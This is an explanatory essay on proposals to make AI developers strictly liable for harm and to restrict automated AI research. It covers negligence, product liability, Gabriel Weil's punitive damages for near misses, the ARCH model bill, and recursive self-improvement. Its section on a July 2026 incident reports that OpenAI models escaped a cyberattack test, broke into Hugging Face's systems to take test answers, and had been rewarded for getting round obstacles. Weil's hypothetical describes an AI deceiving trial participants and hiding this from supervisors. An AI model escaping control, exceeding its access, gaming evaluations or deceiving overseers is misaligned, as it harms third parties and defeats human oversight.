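# Proposals to make AI developers strictly liable for harm and to restrict AI from building AI

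## What strict liability means, and how AI comes to build AI

Strict liability is a legal rule under which whoever causes a harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to write the code, run the experiments or choose the research directions that lead to new AI systems. Scholars, campaigners and legislators have proposed applying strict liability to AI developers, and banning, slowing or rationing automated AI research. A liability rule makes a company pay for harm after it happens and leaves the company to work out how to avoid it, while a restriction on research limits in advance what the company may do. Most of the proposals focus on frontier developers, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models.

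US law puts few duties on AI developers before something goes wrong. Their accountability therefore depends largely on tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on when one party must compensate another for an injury.

### How a person harmed by AI can sue today

In the United States, the only dependable legal claim for a person injured by AI is negligence, which makes whoever caused the harm liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes that no other kind of tort liability clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, and he thinks courts should build on negligence. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil wants strict liability instead, but he reads current law the same way.

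To win a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury the law compensates. The duty is broad for bodily injury and property damage but narrow for purely financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, who may have no claim against the developer even if it was careless. Causation can also be hard to prove. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, which may be guesswork when nobody can trace the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the proof of causation when it would otherwise shut out a whole class of deserving claimants, as they did in the asbestos cases.

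How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving a barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it broke loose and sank. Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner is negligent if he omits a precaution for which

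B < P × L

or, in words, one that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Juries rarely see the formula, since judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, but it shows clearly what negligence leaves out.

In an invented example, a company wants to test a new model, and the test carries a 1% chance of a $500 million accident, an expected harm of $5 million. A $2 million monitoring system would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected harm to $2 million. Because the system would prevent $3 million of expected harm for $2 million, the company would have a duty under negligence law to install it. Installing it would satisfy that duty, and the remaining $2 million of expected harm would fall on whoever gets hurt. Under strict liability, the company would still buy the system, because it costs less than the extra accidents would, but it would also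 bear the remaining $2 million itself.

So in this simple model, the two rules lead the company to take the same precautions, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to run the test at all. If the test is worth $1 million to the company after it has paid for the monitor, the company would run it under negligence but not under strict liability. Weil considers this the right result because society should want developers to hold back when expected liability starts to rival the benefits. But if the test would also bring the public $3 million of benefits that the company cannot charge for, the test is worth running, and the company still wouldn't run it under strict liability. Ramakrishnan stresses this objection because a general-purpose technology is especially likely to produce benefits that its maker doesn't collect.

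The two also disagree about how far a negligence court will look. If a driver in a large SUV hits someone, Weil points out, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed so large a car. By analogy, a developer that ran all the standard safety checks would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the checks were inadequate. Ramakrishnan thinks the analogy misleads. Society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving, but courts have found defendants negligent for carrying on an activity at all when the danger was too great. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. I would be surprised

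 if a court treated the release of a model that its maker knew to be dangerous more gently.

Product liability, a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product, is a second possible route. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes it as strict liability for commercial sellers whose products have defects of design, manufacture or accompanying information. The word "strict" is somewhat overstated, because a common test for a design defect is whether the design's risks outweigh its usefulness, which is close to a test of whether the maker was careless.

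Whether an AI model is a product at all remains open. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, let a claim over a teenager's death go forward on the footing that a chatbot is one. No state court has clearly settled the point for software in general. In February 2026, according to the National Law Review, a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had caused users psychological harm, and OpenAI's filings in the consolidated litigation describe ChatGPT as a ["software based service"](#)

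, a label that could decide the matter if the court accepts it, as the National Law Review points out.

Winning on that question would still leave a large gap. Product liability covers harm from things a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially. If a thief steals a model from a developer's servers, or a model does damage while the developer is using it in-house, nobody has sold anything, and Ramakrishnan concludes that only negligence applies.

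### Abnormally dangerous activities

The third route is strict liability for activities that stay highly risky even when people do them carefully. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the rubble hits a passer-by or the tiger bites a neighbour, the blaster or the owner pays, even if they took precautions.

The modern doctrine goes back to an English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*. John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill. They found disused mine shafts under the site and left them unblocked, and in December 1860 the water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine, causing £937 of damage. The contractors had been careless, but Rylands lost the case even though he had no way of knowing about the shafts. In 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn held that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes is liable for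 the damage if it does. The House of Lords agreed in 1868 and confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

American law turned this into a general test. It appears in the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that the American Law Institute publishes and courts often follow. The second Restatement listed six factors for a court to weigh, including the activity's value to the community. The third dropped that factor and kept two requirements. In the text that Lewis & Clark Law School gives its students, the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Blasting meets both requirements. Driving fails the second, regardless of how many deaths it causes. Steven Shavell (2024), a law and economics scholar at Harvard, calls this exemption for common activities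 a serious policy mistake.

In AI cases, much depends on how a court describes the activity, because using a chatbot is common but only a few companies train frontier models. The first requirement raises a factual dispute about whether careful developers can make such models safe. American judges have tended to assume that care will remove most dangers, which is one reason they apply the doctrine sparingly. The test also covers only physical harm. The American Law Institute is now drafting principles for AI cases, and Ramakrishnan is one of the two scholars in charge. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* likewise limits the project to bodily injury and property damage.

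### How AI comes to build AI

The other proposals concern the use of AI to build AI, which happens inside companies long before any customer sees a model. AI can take over this work in steps.

| Step | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting code | Proposes the next few lines as an engineer types | Design the program, write most of it and check each suggestion |
| Writing most of the code | Produces whole programs from written instructions | Decide what the program should do and review it |
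| Running experiments | Starts training runs, repairs failures and reports results | Choose the experiments and interpret them |
| Choosing what to try | Proposes ideas, tests them and drops the weak ones | Set the goal and the budget |
| Building a successor | Carries the work from first idea to finished model | Nothing on which the process depends |

A company can be on several steps at once, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. Still, the move from running experiments to choosing them matters a great deal. Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, divide AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. They find rapid progress in both, with clearer evidence for software engineering. In one project they cite, Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and let them propose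 and test their own hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days. This project belongs on the fourth step, though people had picked the problem.

The idea that AI could build ever better AI is older than the AI industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

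Good's argument shows that improvement could continue without people, but not how fast. Suppose the first AI-built generation takes twelve months, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never exceeds 24, so in theory any number of generations fits into two years. If each generation takes as long as the last, progress is steady. If good ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress slows. Fist and Khan say that shortages of computing power, diminishing returns to research and a lack of data could slow progress.

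The usual name for this feedback is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build its own successor. It ranges from an engineer using last year's model to debug the code for this year's to full RSI, in which each generation builds the next without human involvement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as the target for a "true automated researcher", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously.

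The phrase "AI writing AI code" is vague because it covers both an autocomplete tool and a system that designs its own replacement. The leading companies already use AI to write most of their code, but that share doesn't show who chose the experiments. A law against AI writing AI code could be read broadly enough to ban tools that programmers have used for years, or so narrowly that it would ban only something no company has yet announced.

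According to Fist and Khan, people who want limits on AI building AI have two main worries. Faster research could bring dangerous capabilities before anyone has built defences, and automating research could leave people less able to notice when it goes wrong. According to Ramakrishnan, companies use their strongest models in-house mainly to improve and automate AI research, and product liability does not cover in-house use.

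### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of other organisations, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off safeguards that normally restrain them for the test. According to the account OpenAI (2026) published on July 21, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and took them from its database. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's own team separately noticed the unusual activity.

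One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, although Fist and Khan describe both as unreleased. The other was an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release and has since deactivated. OpenAI later said in a technical report that the prototype was the main driver of the intrusion.

That report, published in August, also bears on whether OpenAI was careless. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen models reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

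The models reached a few accounts on other outside services and parts of OpenAI's own network. At Hugging Face they obtained some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the Axios report puts a sum on the damage or suggests a large economic loss, though investigating the breach and securing the systems must have cost both companies something. The political effect was larger. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls to restrict AI within days. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and bills in Congress followed.

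Under existing law, Hugging Face would have a plausible case that OpenAI was negligent, largely because of the missed warnings. But stolen data and staff time look more like financial loss than physical damage, which could weaken a negligence claim and probably rule out a claim for an abnormally dangerous activity. Product liability fits badly because the harm came from OpenAI's own test, not from anything it had sold.

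The incident is a useful test for all the proposals that follow because it combined a serious failure of control with modest damage, and it happened during a company's internal testing. Each proposal can be tested by asking whether OpenAI would have had to pay, and how much, or whether the rule would have changed what the company was doing beforehand.

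## Gabriel Weil's proposal: strict liability with punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024) sets out Gabriel Weil's proposal to replace negligence with strict liability. To address catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them, Weil also proposes punitive damages, which are money beyond the victim's loss. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far worse, the developer would pay these damages for the disaster that did not happen. Weil was still proposing both measures in 2026, along with compulsory insurance, according to Harvard Law School's notice of a talk he gave there, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

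### When no known precaution works

Weil calls frontier development abnormally dangerous because nobody, including the leading companies, knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe. Even a developer that takes every known precaution exposes other people to a large risk, and the doctrine exists for such risks. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, he suggests that courts apply the doctrine to training and deploying systems whose properties are hard to predict or control. He accepts that this would extend it a long way. Ramakrishnan expects the argument to weaken with time because dangerous capabilities will spread to more developers, making it harder to call the activity uncommon.

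Weil most wants liability to cover harm that no known precaution would have prevented. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic said a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the catastrophe. Anthropic also described AI safety as a young field whose best practices researchers were still working out. Weil takes that as a reason not to rely on best practice. A company could follow every best practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid.

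The economic argument goes back to Steven Shavell's 1980 article *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $20 million but carries a 1% chance of causing $3 billion in harm, or $30 million in expected harm. The only precaution that would remove the risk costs $40 million. Under Learned Hand's test, skipping the precaution is not negligent, because the precaution costs more than the expected harm it would prevent. A developer liable only for negligence would therefore release the model without it and keep the $20 million, while other people would bear the $30 million in expected harm. Society would be $10 million worse off in expectation. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $10 million by releasing the model without the precaution and $20 million by releasing it with the precaution, so it would not release the model.

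The negligence result depends on the court looking only at the missing precaution. If the court considers the decision to release the model, Hand's test gives the opposite result, because withholding the model costs $20 million and avoids $30 million of expected harm. Weil doubts that a court would consider that decision. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence cannot address "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Ramakrishnan thinks courts can fault the decision to release a dangerous system at all. He found no lawsuit in which an AI developer had argued that the harm was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all say that they took reasonable precautions, and he thinks one that claimed it could not have predicted or prevented the harm would expose itself to punitive damages.

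He is probably right about the flagrant cases. But $20 million and $30 million are close, and a jury would struggle to weigh the total value of a release against its total risk. Strict liability leaves that comparison to the developer instead of the court, and the developer knows the figures best. Weil makes a similar point in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that strict liability is easier to apply than negligence because the court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

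### When the harm is too large to pay for

Either rule works only if the developer can pay. A company with $5 billion of assets loses the same $5 billion whether it causes $10 billion of harm or $200 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the first $5 billion. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, observed that earlier research on AI liability had largely ignored catastrophic losses, and named Weil as the exception.

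Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion of assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can do nothing or buy one of three safety regimes. In the table, the developer's total is the cost of the regime plus its expected liability, which cannot exceed its assets. Society's total is the cost of the regime plus the whole expected harm.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total under strict liability | Society's total |
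|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Strict liability leads the company to buy the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better when liability could bankrupt the company, because a company that takes enough care can escape liability altogether. On his own figures, it works only a little better. If a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company can avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it expects to pay with the basic regime. If the jury would insist on the comprehensive regime, avoiding liability costs $200 million, so the company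 is better off keeping the basic regime and risking liability.

Compensation is also impossible after human extinction, or after a disaster that closes the courts, because nobody can sue. For smaller disasters, the limit depends on how much companies can insure. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil put the largest current policies at around $10 billion, though his paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, $10 billion covers about a thousand deaths. He would start with a low limit and let a developer raise it by showing that it could insure itself for more. Ordinary damages would cover harms below the limit, and the punitive award would account for any risk of harm above it.

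### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's main illustration is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The system was plainly not doing what its makers wanted, and they were lucky to find out this way, because a system willing to wait might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse. Weil supposes the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. He would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each patient.

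He gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm, at the time of training or deployment, from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own ordinary damages, and C_T is the total harm of the payable kind that the developer could expect to cause.
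- E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- E_A is the average of that measure across all the payable harms.

In the clinical trial, each patient has a hundredth of the ordinary damages and the same connection to the larger risk, so S is $2 billion divided by 100. Without the E terms, a developer could train its model to avoid small, embarrassing failures, leave the catastrophic risk unchanged, and never pay damages. Weil acknowledges this danger and wants the formula to weight these terms heavily.

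The award also has to be larger if near misses are unlikely. A deployment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm has an expected harm, N, of $1 billion. If a near miss is certain to happen, a $1 billion award is enough. But if the chance of a near miss is only 1%, the developer expects to pay just $10 million. For the expected payment to be $1 billion, the award must be $1 billion divided by 0.01, or $100 billion.

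Weil is inconsistent about this step. His formula divides by the harm that the developer could expect to cause. If "expect" has its usual statistical meaning, this term already includes the 1%. Yet he also says that estimating it only requires working out how much harm the system has actually done, and his clinical trial example charges only $2 billion, which is correct only if some such failure was certain. In the $10 trillion example, the two readings give awards that differ by a factor of a hundred.

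Estimating N is harder still. Weil would have evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it could carry out each one and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the results gives a minimum, because the evaluators may have missed some. The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have at the time. In the AXRP interview, Weil expected the two sides' experts to disagree and accepted that juries would often get the number wrong. He thinks this does little damage as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

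He points out that regulators also need to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, to decide how strict to be. That is true, but a much rougher estimate is often enough. An agency can require developers to cut hacking tests off from the internet without deciding whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million, whereas under Weil's formula that difference changes the award by a factor of a thousand.

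### Constitutional limits and company assets

Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could rarely prove in an AI case. Weil also concedes that no court has based a punitive award on a harm that never happened, and that courts could not easily relax these rules for AI alone. He therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route.

Legislation would not remove the constitutional problem. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court threw out a $2 million punitive award to a man whose new car BMW had repainted without telling him. The award was 500 times his ordinary damages of $4,000. The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in ordinary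 damages, and said that few awards far beyond a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process.

The punitive award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times the ordinary damages. If the near miss in the $10 trillion example did $10 million of harm, a $100 billion award would be 10,000 times the ordinary damages. At a ratio of nine to one, the plaintiffs could collect $90 million in punitive damages, less than a thousandth of what the deterrence argument requires.

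Weil has a point when he says that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of damages, and the justices in the leading opinion considered how much the victim would have lost if the defendant's scheme had worked. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of the catastrophe Weil has in mind would be outside the lawsuit. A statute that fixed the penalty in advance might have a better chance in court, since courts compare punitive awards with the penalties that legislatures set, but an award hundreds or thousands of times the plaintiff's loss would still be at serious risk of being struck down.

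Even without the constitutional limits, few companies could pay $100 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a net profit of about that much in 2024. A younger developer that depends on investors' money would more likely go bankrupt, so the judgment-proof problem would return in the near-miss cases that were meant to solve it. If the developer can pay only $10 billion, it expects to pay $100 million for near misses, a tenth of the $1 billion risk it creates.

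Weil acknowledges that if there are 1,000 warning shots for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms only up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company can pay or insure. The $10 trillion example has 100 warning shots for each catastrophe, so if a company can pay or insure $10 billion, punitive damages can cover harms only up to $1 trillion. If warning shots are rarer than that, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the US does for new drugs.

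### Control, benefits and delay

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) likens calls for across-the-board strict liability for AI to a "siren song". Much of the resistance arises because developers do not control their users. Ramakrishnan imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns enough from it to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. He also imagines a university that carelessly retrains a sound model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay in either case. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can hardly foresee them all or insure against them.

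Weil's rule is narrower, covering only harm that results from what makes the activity abnormally dangerous, and a programming lesson hardly qualifies. Where several companies contributed to a system, he would let the victim sue any whose own part was abnormally dangerous, and in most states a defendant that pays all the damages can recover a share from the others. He also helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, which places liability on users first and which he defends in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). His example is an AI agent that a user tells to start a profitable business and that secretly steals identities. The developer would pay only if the agent's conduct would be wrongful if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

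That answers the objection for systems that go wrong by themselves. The objection still applies to deliberate misuse, because someone must decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. An AI that can attack a power grid unaided presumably counts. Ramakrishnan asks whether an AI that can find flaws in complicated software would count too, since defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to weigh risks against benefits, as negligence law already does. Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous products, such as guns, as opposed to their users.

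Strict liability can also deter work whose benefits the developer doesn't collect, such as the test described earlier that was worth $1 million to the company and $3 million to the public. Weil would address this with grants, tax credits or prizes. For that test, any subsidy above $1 million would be enough. He regards reducing developers' liability as a badly targeted subsidy.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy to the company doesn't change how it trains its model to answer particular questions. An answer about the safe dose of a common medicine, for example, might help a worried parent or someone planning self-harm. A developer that must pay whenever the answer contributes to a death will train the model to say too little, however large its subsidy. I think this is the best argument against a broad rule, but it is weaker against a narrow one. If strict liability covers only loss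 of control and a short list of catastrophic capabilities, harm from answers about medicine stays under negligence.

Courts may also act too late, because lawsuits take years and a judge cannot announce a rule before a case arrives. Weil agrees and adds that if AI advances very fast, the early cases might not finish in time to influence anyone. Because developers respond to the liability they expect, he argues that a legislature should enact the rule before the first big case. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state bill that does this for strict liability. A law would still do little to restrain executives who sincerely believe their systems are safe. Weil's solution for them is compulsory insurance, which would force a developer to persuade a more cautious outsider before going ahead.

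### The July 2026 incident

Weil's rule would cover OpenAI's escaped models more easily than product liability does, because it applies to the dangerous activity and does not require a sale. Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But the doctrine is restricted to physical harm, so in practice Hugging Face would need a statute that also covered stolen data and cleanup costs. Ordinary damages under such a statute would be modest.

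The outcome would depend almost entirely on the punitive award. A model that breaks out of a test and into another company's servers is close to a textbook near miss. Some of the measures that could have prevented it, such as tighter isolation or a quicker response to the June alert, would also reduce the risk of a worse escape. But they would not reduce the risk of catastrophes that begin with a customer misusing a model, so the incident is only partly tied to the larger risk.

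Suppose, for illustration, that Hugging Face lost $5 million. If a jury put the chance that the test would lead to a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in a million, punitive damages equal to the expected harm would be $10 million, twice the ordinary damages and well within the Supreme Court's limits. At one in 10,000, they would be $1 billion, 200 times the ordinary damages and probably unconstitutional. It is hard to see what evidence would let a jury choose between those two probabilities. If the jury also divided by the chance of a near miss, as the deterrence argument requires, both awards would be larger.

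Hugging Face could argue that staff who let the test continue after an alert had disregarded a known risk, which might allow punitive damages under existing law. OpenAI could answer that the staff had made an honest mistake. With $1 billion at stake, the company would have had a strong reason to isolate the test properly, though ordinary negligence law already gave it some reason.

The same threat would have made OpenAI's August report expensive to publish, because a plaintiff would use what it disclosed about the earlier warnings and the flawed training to argue that the catastrophic risk was high. Ramakrishnan warns that liability already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, and that strict liability can make this worse because any evidence that a model caused harm becomes more costly to the company that holds it. OpenAI could not have kept the July intrusion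 secret, because Hugging Face had detected it independently. But a developer whose model escaped without any outsider noticing would have a strong financial reason to say nothing.

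## A model state law making developers pay for catastrophes

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute that would write strict liability for frontier AI into state law, but only for very large harms. A model bill is a ready-made text that any state legislator can introduce. Alex Tsalidis of the institute published the ARCH Act on July 24, 2026, under the heading *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, three days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped.

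The Act declares developing, training and releasing a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, and makes the developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicts that courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Besides Weil's economic case, the Future of Life Institute gives a practical reason for a statute, because victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence about a model's design, training and safety is inside the developer's labs.

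### What counts as a catastrophe

Harm is catastrophic under the Act if it meets any one of four triggers:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The Act counts deaths and injuries from a single event or over any twelve months, across all of one developer's models. It also adds up property damage over twelve months. The Act would apply to a company whose models caused nine deaths a month for a year, a total of 108, but not to one whose models caused eight a month, a total of 96.

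This way of counting makes the Act broader than its name suggests. Suppose a chatbot's bad health advice causes one death a year for every 5 million users. A company with 500 million users would reach 100 deaths and be strictly liable for all of them. A competitor with 50 million users and an equally risky chatbot would cause ten deaths and owe nothing under the Act. Neither company would get credit for lives its chatbot saved. Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability would make models give too little information about medicines therefore applies to the biggest companies, even though the Act is meant for catastrophes.

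The Act sets no numerical threshold for the infrastructure trigger. It takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which covers systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety, and adds systems that are equally vital to the state alone. A court would still have to decide whether, say, a one-hour regional blackout is a "significant disruption". The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties on top of the victims' damages. These are capped at $5 million per violation for the other kinds of catastrophe but have no such cap for infrastructure, so a blackout that killed nobody could bring a larger penalty than an event that killed a thousand people.

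The Act covers only developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. The draft puts the figure in square brackets, which usually means that each legislature may choose its own. The Act also applies only if the developer's model can do at least two kinds of thinking, such as language and planning, and could cause a catastrophe on the Act's scale.

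The computing threshold is easy to check and exempts small companies. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a company that reached the same capabilities with half the computing power would also be exempt. The capability test is simple to apply after a catastrophe has shown what the model can do, but much harder for a developer to apply beforehand.

### Who pays

Liability falls on the "chain of development", meaning every frontier developer whose work on the model, or on an earlier model it came from, contributed to the harm. The chain can include the company that trained the original model, another that substantially retrained it, and one that published its weights (the trained parameters that determine how it behaves). A developer whose contribution was too remote is not liable.

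These developers are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can demand the whole sum from any one of them, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares. The court sets the shares based on how much each developer contributed to the harmful capability and to the way the model was deployed, and on how closely its actions preceded the harm.

Suppose company A trains a model, company B retrains it to act as an agent, and the agent causes $2 billion of damage. Both are frontier developers, and a court finds A 70% responsible and B 30%. The victims can sue either company or both for the full $2 billion, but they cannot collect more than that in total. If B pays everything, it can claim $1.4 billion from A, though that claim is worthless if A has gone bankrupt.

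| What the companies can pay | A's final cost | B's final cost | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay in full | $1.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $0 |
| A has nothing | $0 | $2 billion | $0 |
| B has nothing | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| A has $0.5 billion, B has $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |

If each company owed only its own share, A's bankruptcy would cost the victims $1.4 billion. The Act moves that loss to B, which was responsible for less than a third of the harm. This is hard on B, but unlike the victims, B chose to build on A's model and could have checked A's safety record and finances first. In 2023, the Institute for Law & AI recommended to Congress that AI harms carry joint and several liability, arguing that the costs should fall on those most able to prevent the harm.

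Under joint and several liability, victims can collect only as much money as the developers have. The Act doesn't require developers to carry insurance, and it has nothing like Weil's punitive damages for near misses. It applies only to very large harms, where developers are most likely to be judgment-proof.

Everyone outside the chain is exempt, including companies that deploy a model, cloud hosts, resellers, universities and ordinary users. A small company that fine-tunes a frontier model is also exempt, because it has never done a training run of the required size. A developer cannot gain the exemption by working through a subsidiary under the same management. Exempt parties can still be sued under other laws, so a hospital that used a model carelessly could be sued for negligence.

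### Open-weight models

Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open-weight model hosted in the cloud and the agent harms another company. Current law doesn't settle this. If the harm is catastrophic, the Act makes the developer that published the weights pay, and the business and the cloud host owe nothing under it.

The developer's liability lasts for five years after release and covers models that others derive from the original. A company that published a model's weights in January 2027 could be liable for an attack in December 2031, even if someone else had removed the safeguards. Its liability would have ended by February 2032, although nobody could recall the copies still in circulation.

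This part of the Act covers only "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm, which makes it less strict than the rest. Victims have to persuade a court that a reasonable developer would have foreseen this kind of harm, as they would in a negligence case, but they don't have to show that the developer could have prevented it. The test may exclude very little deliberate misuse, because developers know that people remove safeguards from open-weight models. It matters more when a model fails in a way nobody had imagined, which is the kind of failure Weil most wants strict liability to cover.

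Oddly, a developer that keeps its weights private, and so can monitor users and cut them off, is liable for unforeseeable catastrophes, while one that publishes its weights and gives up all control is not. Victims might try to avoid the foreseeability test by relying on the Act's general rule, since the chain of development includes companies that publish weights. The developer would answer that the specific clause overrides the general rule.

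The clause also has a drafting error. It applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the Act never defines. The numbering of the Act's definitions jumps from 3 to 5, so definition 4 may be missing. A legislature would have to fix this before passing the bill.

### Contracts, and AI that acts on its own

According to the institute, frontier developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses that cannot test or fix the underlying model. A customer might promise to indemnify the developer, which means paying any damages a court awards against the developer. The Act voids such promises unless another frontier developer makes them. It also overrides terms of service that limit liability or send disputes to private arbitration. The arbitration rule may not survive a legal challenge, because the US Supreme Court has held that federal law overrides state bans on arbitrating particular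 kinds of claim. But many victims of a catastrophe will never have agreed to any terms.

Read literally, the Act's ban on indemnity would void a developer's insurance against the liability the Act creates. Liability insurance is a contract in which someone other than a frontier developer, the insurer, promises to indemnify and defend the policyholder. Without it, victims could recover only from the developer's own assets. The institute almost certainly did not intend this, and one sentence exempting insurance policies would fix it.

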